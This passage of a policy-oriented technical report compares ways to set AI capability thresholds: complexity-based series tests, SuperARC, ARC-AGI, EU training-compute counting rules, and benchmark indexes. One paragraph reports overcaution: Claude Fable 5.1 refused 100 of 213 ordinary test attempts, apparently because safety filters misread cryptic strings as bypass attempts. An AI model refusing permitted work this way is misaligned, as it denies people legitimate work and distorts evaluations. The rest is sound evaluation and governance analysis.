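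The pipeline next checks that the item has only one defensible answer. The composer writes rival rules that fit the opening terms but continue differently, and the pipeline adds some standard ones, such as repeating the opening forever. The item fails with that number of opening terms if any rival takes at most a set margin more bits than the shortest correct description. For the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, the margin is 20.6 bits, the length of the shortest way to say "except here". The shortest correct description of the months series took 128.3 bits, so any rival at or below 148.9 bits would have disqualified it. The shortest rival took 159.5 bits, so five opening terms were enough. When a rival is too close, the pipeline shows more terms, up to 60.

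In the last step, certification, the reference model has to continue the series itself with as little help as possible. Given only the five terms of the months series, Qwen3-14B failed. With the 38.4-bit hint "nth month", it got four of 20 terms right. With the 39.5-bit hint "month names reversed", it got all 20 right after 1,792 tokens. The item's difficulty is therefore 39.5 + log₂ 1,792 = 50.3 bits. A model too weak to solve an item unaided can still certify it, because it gets a hint that the test-takers don't.

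Hernández-Orallo made 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B, a small downloadable model, 71 of those had a single defensible answer and 51 passed certification. Twelve other models then took the test, from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Each had three attempts to give the next five terms, and an attempt failed if any term was wrong.

Across the 51 items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. The six strongest models succeeded in 98% of attempts on items below 50 bits, 65% between 100 and 150 bits, and 19% above 190 bits. Simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in the full description with the lowest Kt has a correlation of −0.70, and leaving out running time changes the correlation of −0.79 by only 0.01. Kt has a clearer advantage on the harder half of the items,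 where its correlation with the six strongest models' success is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the composer's original rule.

A model's ability on this scale is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to one half. Ten of the twelve models also appear in Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For those ten, the two rankings correlate at +0.76, and the linear correlation is +0.87 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.97). The agreement is encouraging, but ten models that range from weak to very strong would probably rank in much the same order on most sensible tests.

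Refusals make some of the scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, possibly because its safety filters misclassified cryptic strings as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Fable. Anthropic models without this fallback refused mainly on hard items, so the other model may have affected Fable's results most near the top of the scale. A rule that puts duties on a particular model would need a score for that model alone.

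### How the examiner changes the scale

Hernández-Orallo repeated the process using Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-14B, and then Phi-4-reasoning, from a different developer, as the reference model. *Artificiality's First Exam* uses the term "supra-intelligence window" for the range of valid items that are mostly too hard for a model, starting at the difficulty where its success rate falls below one third. A test needs items in this range so that stronger models can score higher.

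| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified items | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Hardest certified item | 380 bits | 190 bits | 187 bits |
| Difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third | 190 bits | 283 bits | 178 bits |
| Window for GPT-5.6 Sol | 190–380 bits | none | 178–187 bits |

The window disappears with Qwen3-8B as the examiner, because GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve would reach one third at 283 bits and Qwen3-8B could not certify any item above 190. Qwen3-8B needs longer descriptions than Qwen3-14B for the same series, and it can't follow the instructions for the hardest series. The description of the months item is 50 bits long with Qwen3-14B, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the complete rule.

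The examiners rank the twelve test-takers almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But abilities are about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, so a rule with a cut-off of 150 bits could cover a model with one examiner and not the other. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits with Qwen3-14B, which is below the cut-off, and a little over 200 bits with Qwen3-8B, which is above it.

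A rule could deal with this by naming one examiner and keeping a frozen copy of it. This is more practical than choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence, because the examiner already exists and runs on a single modest graphics chip. A trigger would also benefit considerably because a regulator could check the difficulty of the items itself and order new ones that no developer had seen.

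However, only ten items lie above 190 bits, which is too few to set a cut-off there. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Two of the ten have high values because their descriptions spell out lists of names, and the six strongest models solved those two in most attempts. The search for descriptions can also miss a short one, which makes an item look harder than it is. The pipeline assigned 38.0 bits to "Months reversed", for example, but never tried that description for the months item.

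Kt could also understate an item's difficulty, which could be a more serious error. A rule based on a good cipher is short to state, so its Kt would be low, but nobody could solve the item because the output gives no clue to the rule. The first battery contained no such items because the small reference models can't carry out the calculations without a computer. They might appear in a battery built with a stronger examiner.

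### The dispute over SuperARC

Hernández-Orallo wants a test to reward knowledge as well as reasoning. Another group working from the same theory regards knowledge as contamination. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026, asked language models for formulas that reproduce short sequences of zeros and ones. A model can answer correctly by simply printing the sequence, by listing the positions of the ones, or by finding a real formula. The score is

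φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are real formulas, lists of positions and printed copies, and each δ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well those answers compress the sequence.

GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. It listed positions every time, and its compression factor of 0.419, divided by 10, gives about 0.042. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave no correct answers and scored 0.000. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while their scores on other benchmarks rise. King's College London told the public in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* that leading models are still far from general intelligence.

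The group's own method gets a perfect 1.000, which the paper acknowledges is "by design". The method runs a very large number of small programs and records what they print, which gives it short programs for short sequences. The same method supplies the complexity estimates used in the scoring. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how a competitor built on other principles should perform.

*Artificiality's First Exam* objects that SuperARC uses a fixed stock of sequences and does not check for other plausible continuations. Hernández-Orallo also finds it unsurprising that models mostly print such sequences. This objection has force because a short string without a pattern may have no description shorter than itself, so printing it is the right answer. The models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to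 memory and restricted the main score to binary sequences. Removing knowledge from the test is a doubtful improvement for a safety rule, since knowing the relevant facts is part of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

The scale would also make a poor trigger, because a cut-off could cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. GPT-4o Mini printed every sequence and scored 0.008, while GPT-5.2 tried and failed and scored 0.000. The results also do not establish that language models can only retrieve sequences from their training data. On C-test ONE's newly written series, the six strongest models succeeded in about two thirds of attempts at medium difficulty. Continuing a series is easier than writing a formula for it, but it still requires finding the pattern.

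*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) sets a similar task but doesn't claim to detect superintelligence. Models that write code are given a sequence and must write a short program that outputs it. The test measures how often the programs work and how much they compress the sequence.

An older line of work measured compression without requiring a program. A language model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost in a straight line as the bits per character fell. This suggested that measuring compression could be an easy substitute for running many tests. Since then, developers have relied much more on later stages of training and on long reasoning before an answer, and *Artificiality's First Exam* argues that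 prediction error is therefore no longer a suitable measure of general capability.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to treating skill itself as intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or build it into the program. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the definition is

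intelligence = average over tasks of [w × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers the courses of training that bring the system to a required level of skill at the task. Each course has probability p, and w is the value of that skill. P is priors, the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. E is experience, the relevant information it took in during training. GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply.

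Two hypothetical systems reach the same skill on one task, with w = 1, a single course of training and GD = 0.6. The first has P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has P = 0.3 and E = 0.9, so it scores 0.6/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal marks. Chollet defines GD, P and E through Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of reference machine.

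Chollet published his definition of intelligence together with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, to make the comparison between people and machines fairer. Each puzzle gives few examples and the test puzzles are kept secret, which limits how much relevant experience a test-taker can have.

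The score, however, is the share of puzzles solved, and nobody calculates P, E or GD. *Artificiality's First Exam* says that the formalism "plays no operative role in the test", since people designed most of the items by hand and calibrated their difficulty on other people. A developer can therefore still raise its score by using more computation. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, reported 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% when the model used about 172 times as much computation.

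ARC Prize has responded to rising scores by publishing harder versions of its ARC benchmark. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet et al., 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. The score still doesn't account for how much the system learned in training. At the launch in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that the best AI systems scored under 1%.

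Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A law that imposed a duty at a score of 75% would cover Fable 5.2 but not Astra on the standard setup, although Astra scores 100% with different software around it. The 100% score is more relevant to a rule about what a model can do, because users can also give a model better tools and instructions. But a setup adapted for one company's models does not allow a fair comparison with another's. If the law used each model's best result, someone would have to decide how much adaptation was enough.

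If the law named a setup, it would be clear which figure applies, but the cut-off could still become outdated. If lawmakers had chosen 50% in March as a distant warning level, a model would have passed it by November on either setup. On the adapted setup, a score of 100% is already on record, so no cut-off could single out a more capable successor, and lawmakers would need a new test.

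## Training compute: how it is counted and why it loses meaning over time

A developer can calculate a model's training compute with a few multiplications, often before training starts. The result doesn't depend on a reference machine or on the software around a test. But the same amount of compute produces models of different ability from year to year, so a cut-off that made sense when lawmakers wrote it can soon correspond to a different level of ability.

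### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. One uses the model's design. For a large language model of the usual type, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from the work done for each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them P is the part in use.

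The other method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilization, the average share of peak speed the chips reach. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

A hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters is trained on 13 trillion tokens. The estimate based on its design is 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's cut-off of 10^25. The hardware estimate depends on the chips and how long they ran, in this case 8,000 Nvidia H100s for 27 days, or 2.33 million seconds. The European Commission (2025) uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip and a utilization of 50% in its examples. With those figures, the hardware estimate is 8,000 × (2.33 × 10^6) × (9.89 ×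 10^14) × 0.5 = 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates nearly agree, but at a utilization of 55% the hardware estimate would be 1.02 × 10^25, above the cut-off.

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. For the invented model, this margin gives a range of 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 30% in about ten weeks.

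### What counts under the EU's rules

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text) and the fine-tuning that follows. If a developer builds a model by merging or reusing the parameters of earlier models, the compute used to train those models counts too. An operation on low-precision numbers counts as much as one on high-precision numbers.

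The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, counts if the public has no access to the data. Suppose the developer used a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens privately, then selected 200 billion of them for the invented model's 13 trillion training tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the 2 trillion tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Discarded tokens count too, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model passes the cut-off. It would have stayed below if only the selected tokens counted. If the developer had found the same data in a public collection, the compute used to generate it would not count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

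Providers may also leave out compute used for tests of the model, failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something. They don't have to count the training of a reward model, which grades another model's answers during training, or of the larger "teacher" model that a smaller model learns to imitate in distillation.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The company often can't find out the original figure. For models with systemic risk, it can then use a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Few modifications come near one third. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute, and the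 largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

### The case for a first filter

Much of Heim and Koessler's argument is that compute can be estimated before training begins. A company has to estimate it to budget for a run on tens of thousands of chips, so a regulator can require strong security during training, when a thief could already steal the model. Cost also rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a high cut-off leaves out most startups and university labs.

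Scaling laws suggest a link between compute and ability, but larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. This is a good reason to use compute to identify the leading models, but it is weaker evidence about what a model below a compute threshold can do.

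*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that cost and compute thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

The argument applies less well to specialized models. Biological tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute is a suitable measure for such tools.

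### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, thought compute a poor filter even for general-purpose models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones because better data and training methods made up for their size. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

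These comparisons use the number of parameters, which is only one factor in training compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP), because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have been trained with more compute. Hooker's general point still holds, since developers who remove duplicates and poor text from their data can reach the same performance with less training. Heim and Koessler accept this but describe it as gradual progress that a regulator can follow, not as a way for one developer to escape a rule.

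Hooker also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of the case for policymakers, contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, where good evidence ties the measurement directly to harm. Nobody has comparable evidence for training compute. Heim and Koessler largely agree about the uncertainty, which is why they would attach only scrutiny and provisional precautions to the number.

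Some objections to compute thresholds no longer fully apply in the EU. Hooker objected that laws did not define how to count FLOP, which made the number easy to manipulate, but the Commission's guidelines have since settled much of this. She also argued that the thresholds applied to almost no model then in use, which is no longer true of the EU's.

### When a little compute buys a lot of ability

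Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, described three newer problems in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to ability. Now computing operations vary much more in how much they improve a model, the count leaves out some important ones, and a finished model's abilities also depend on the tools around it.

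Reasoning training shows how much training operations can differ in their effect on capability. It teaches a model, largely by trial and error, to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while o1, which had reasoning training, scored 77%. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Both this estimate and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o are best guesses. Part of the gain also comes from the longer reasoning o1 writes when it answers, which uses more compute each time.

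Even so, the result exposes a gap in the EU's rule on modification. A company could add reasoning training on this scale to another developer's model and change what it can do, while staying far below the one-third threshold. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is also out of date. They reasoned that fine-tuning used little compute and that scaling laws describe pre-training. But the compute for reasoning training later grew about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. The EU's broader count is the better choice, though a plain sum still counts an hour of pre-training the same as an hour of reasoning training on the same chips.

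A strong model can be trained with far less compute than the EU's threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then built R1-Zero by adding reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates took about one fifth as much compute. During the reasoning training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. The total compute was about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 40% of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the model's training compute would give it no reason to investigate.

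Distillation widens the gap between counted compute and ability. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 3 × 10^24 to train a student, the EU's rules leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. But including it would put every student of a large teacher over the cut-off, however small and weak. The rules also exclude reward models from the total, although OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

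### Compute spent after training

A finished model can also do better by generating more reasoning before it answers, which doesn't change its training compute. For the hypothetical 120-billion-parameter model, writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly 2 × (1.2 × 10^11) × 10^5 = 2.4 × 10^16 operations, or about one part in 400 million of its training compute. It is therefore practical for a user to have the model generate a hundred times more reasoning than usual on an important problem.

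*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute, known as inference compute, could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But the paper notes that a model like GPT-4 would probably waste most of a 100,000-fold increase, because the gains level off until researchers find better ways to use the compute. The 172-fold increase in compute raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by about 12 percentage points, compared with o1's gain of 29 points on the science test.

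A legislature could try to add inference compute to the total, but the result would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know in advance. The paper therefore considers a second, lower training cut-off alongside the main one. This would cover more of the models that long reasoning could make more capable, but also many that nobody would use that way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can also change a model's abilities, typically with less than 1% of the pre-training compute. A cut-off low enough to allow for every such improvement would cover a great many ordinary models.

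### How fast a fixed number drifts

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months (3.32 halvings).

The cost of using a model has fallen much faster. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

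| What changes | Stated rate | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a given performance | Halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 2.2 years (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Compute in large training runs | Grows 4-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Operations per dollar on machine-learning chips | Doubles every 2.1 years | 7 years |
| Cost of using a model to reach a given score | Falls 13-fold a year | 0.9 years |

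A regulator should not use the 13-fold figure to adjust a training cut-off, because cheaper chips and lower prices can each reduce the cost of an answer without changing how much compute a developer needs for training. The figure still matters because when use is cheap, more people can afford to attempt an attack, and each can make more attempts.

The EU based its threshold on technology from late 2023, about three years ago. If training efficiency has kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers can now match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or one twenty-third as much. The uncertainty in their estimate puts this figure between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Their data end in 2023, so the estimate misses most of the effect of reasoning training, which would lower the figure further for tasks such as mathematics.

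The EU's threshold has therefore become too high to catch some models with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023, which can now be trained with far less compute. It has also become too low to single out the largest training runs, which are now far above it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and described a cut-off below that range as very cautious. xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. As the frontier moves up, the EU's threshold is becoming very cautious in this sense, though no one decided that it should.

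### How many models a cut-off captures

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 51 and 119 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a median of 77, and between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It also forecasts that the number of models added each year will keep growing.

The paper also considers a cut-off that moves with the frontier, covering any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This rule would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range from 6 to 35. At 15 a year, that adds up to about 60 models from 2025 through 2028, which is the figure to compare with the running total.

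Published counts can test these forecasts only loosely. An undated list from Epoch AI contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. That is below the forecast range for the end of 2026, but the list may be well out of date and omits models that developers have kept private. At the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would put the total a little above 100 at the end of 2028, while *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median of 81. The two projections agree on the scale of the increase, but both extrapolate from past trends. The moving rule is harder to check because it requires knowing the compute of the largest training run.

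Epoch AI's method also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily verify compute. If a developer publishes neither the size of its model and data nor details of its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from benchmark performance. Such an estimate can't serve as independent evidence that compute predicts performance. A regulator who can demand records from the developer or its cloud provider can verify compute better than a researcher who has only the published scores.

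### Fixed and moving cut-offs

Lawmakers can set a number and ask a regulator to update it, as the EU did, or write a formula that changes the number automatically. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary. Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware confusing. Cheaper chips matter only because they let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and they do not make that model more capable.

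Better training methods are a reason to lower the cut-off, because less compute now gives the same ability. They can also justify raising it, because more small developers can afford to train a covered model and the regulator has more developers to oversee. Society may meanwhile get better at defending itself, which could make an ability less dangerous than it was when the cut-off was set. Heim and Koessler also read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, as referring to whichever models are most advanced at the time. On that reading, the Commission should raise the cut-off as the frontier advances.

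Hooker prefers an automatic rule that covers a top percentile of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures rather than on compute alone. Under such a rule, the regulator's workload would vary with the number of releases. The top 5% is 10 models in a year with 200 releases and 100 in a year with 2,000. A rule tied to the largest training run avoids this, but developers could not be sure in advance whether it would cover a planned model, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold first. The regulator could address this by publishing a fixed threshold before each year begins.

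Raising the cut-off as the frontier advances also exempts models whose abilities have not changed. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and the rule covers anything above a tenth of that. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the cut-off rises from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If the compute needed to reach a given performance also halves every eight months, a developer can by then match the original 10^26 FLOP model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 128 times below the new cut-off. This is acceptable if the rule exists to give regulators an early look at models with unprecedented abilities. It is bad if the original model could help someone build a weapon, because many more developers can by then afford to train its equivalent.

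A regulator could try to keep a threshold tied to a fixed level of ability by using "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better methods. If a new method needs half as much compute for the same performance, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that uses it counts as 10^25. This requires choosing a measure of performance. Prediction error is easy to measure but is little better than raw compute as an indicator of danger. If a benchmark is used instead, the adjusted number is as easy to manipulate as the benchmark score, and nobody can calculate it before training. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, although companies can use it internally to decide when to test a model.

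## One capability number from many benchmarks

Adjusting training compute for better methods requires a measure of performance. A single benchmark is a poor measure because it covers a narrow set of tasks and, by Epoch AI's estimate, tends to saturate within one to three years. Capability indexes combine scores from many benchmarks into one number, and researchers have built them in two ways. The first requires a score for every model on every benchmark and uses the weighted sum that spreads the models out most. The second works even when many scores are missing, by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model.

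### A weighted sum for the EU

The AI Act uses training compute only to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests measuring these capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and do not speak for the Commission.

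Their method is principal component analysis. It treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores, and looks for the direction in which the points are most spread out. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, most of the spread lies along one direction, the first principal component. A model's position along it is

score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

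where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result, sᵢ measures how widely the results vary, and wᵢ is the weight that the analysis gives the benchmark. Dividing by sᵢ stops a benchmark from dominating merely because its results vary a lot. A score of zero is average for the models in the table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first component accounted for 69% of the variance, and the next two for 18% and 6%. With the averages and spreads filled in, the equation becomes

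score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPQA has the largest multiplier mainly because its results vary least. Before that adjustment the four weights are nearly equal, between 23% and 26% of the total.

The regulator would choose a reference model, and that model's score would be the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o as an arbitrary illustration, and said that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, ranks directly below GPT-4o.

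| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH, hardest level | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.93 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.017, to the capability number. Four more correct answers would put Mistral Large over the threshold. But if we treat the 198 questions as a sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, the standard error for a model that gets 42% right is about seven questions. Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, reduces the random variation in a model's answers but not the error from sampling only 198 questions.

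The order of the two models also depends on the weights, which the regulator may set itself in a simplified version of the proposal. With equal weights, GPT-4o stays ahead, but if the regulator gave mathematics 29% of the weight and split the rest equally, Mistral Large would come first.

Running every test on every model would be wasteful, so the proposal tests models in three steps, with illustrative score thresholds. The developer first runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% is not considered to have high-impact capabilities. The second step is GPQA and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only a model that passes both steps takes the remaining tests and gets an index score. In a real version, the remaining tests would include samples from two benchmarks with longer tasks, such as fixing bugs in existing software. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too demanding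 if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

### A stable ranking with a serious mistake in it

To see how much the ranking depends on details, Hobbhahn and colleagues perturbed the data and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that 23 pairs switched order.

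| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 points in every result | 0.97 |
| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 on average |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 on average |

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is reasonable for the ranking as a whole, but most of the 528 pairs of models have scores far enough apart to keep their order under almost any disturbance, while a cut-off depends on the few models near it. Errors of 2.5 points in each benchmark result would typically move a model's index score by about 0.13, enough to give Mistral Large roughly a one-in-three chance of crossing GPT-4o's original score.

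None of these checks would have caught the largest error in the table. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, ranked fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their elicitation of R1 was broken, that there may be other such cases, and that a real system would need much more rigor.

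There seem to be other cases. R1 got 7% on GPQA, although guessing among four options gives about 25%. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, solved 80% of the programming problems but got under 2% on GPQA and came second from last. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues may have estimated that figure statistically, as they did for the few results they were missing.

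Such errors also affect the weights, because principal component analysis is most sensitive to the models farthest from the average. The three lowest-scoring models (R1, QwQ and Llama-2-13B, which scored zero on three of the four tests) contribute about 38% of the spread along the first component. Some of the 69% therefore probably reflects which models failed to produce usable answers, and a table without these errors might give a different figure.

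The main concern is that a broken test setup nearly always lowers a score and so can exempt a model from the rule. R1's 50% on MMLU-Pro is below the first cut-off in the three-step procedure, so R1 would never have reached the index. A regulator could catch many of these cases by rejecting any result below the level of guessing and by counting unfinished answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also let a regulator replace the developer's result with its own if the regulator's were substantially better, which would correct both accidental and deliberate errors.

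### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a full table, and few models have taken all the same tests. Old models never took the new benchmarks, and developers stop running the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method that works with gaps. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its central equation is

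score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the equation predicts a score of 50%. If the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope α_b is large, and a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The logistic function σ keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%.

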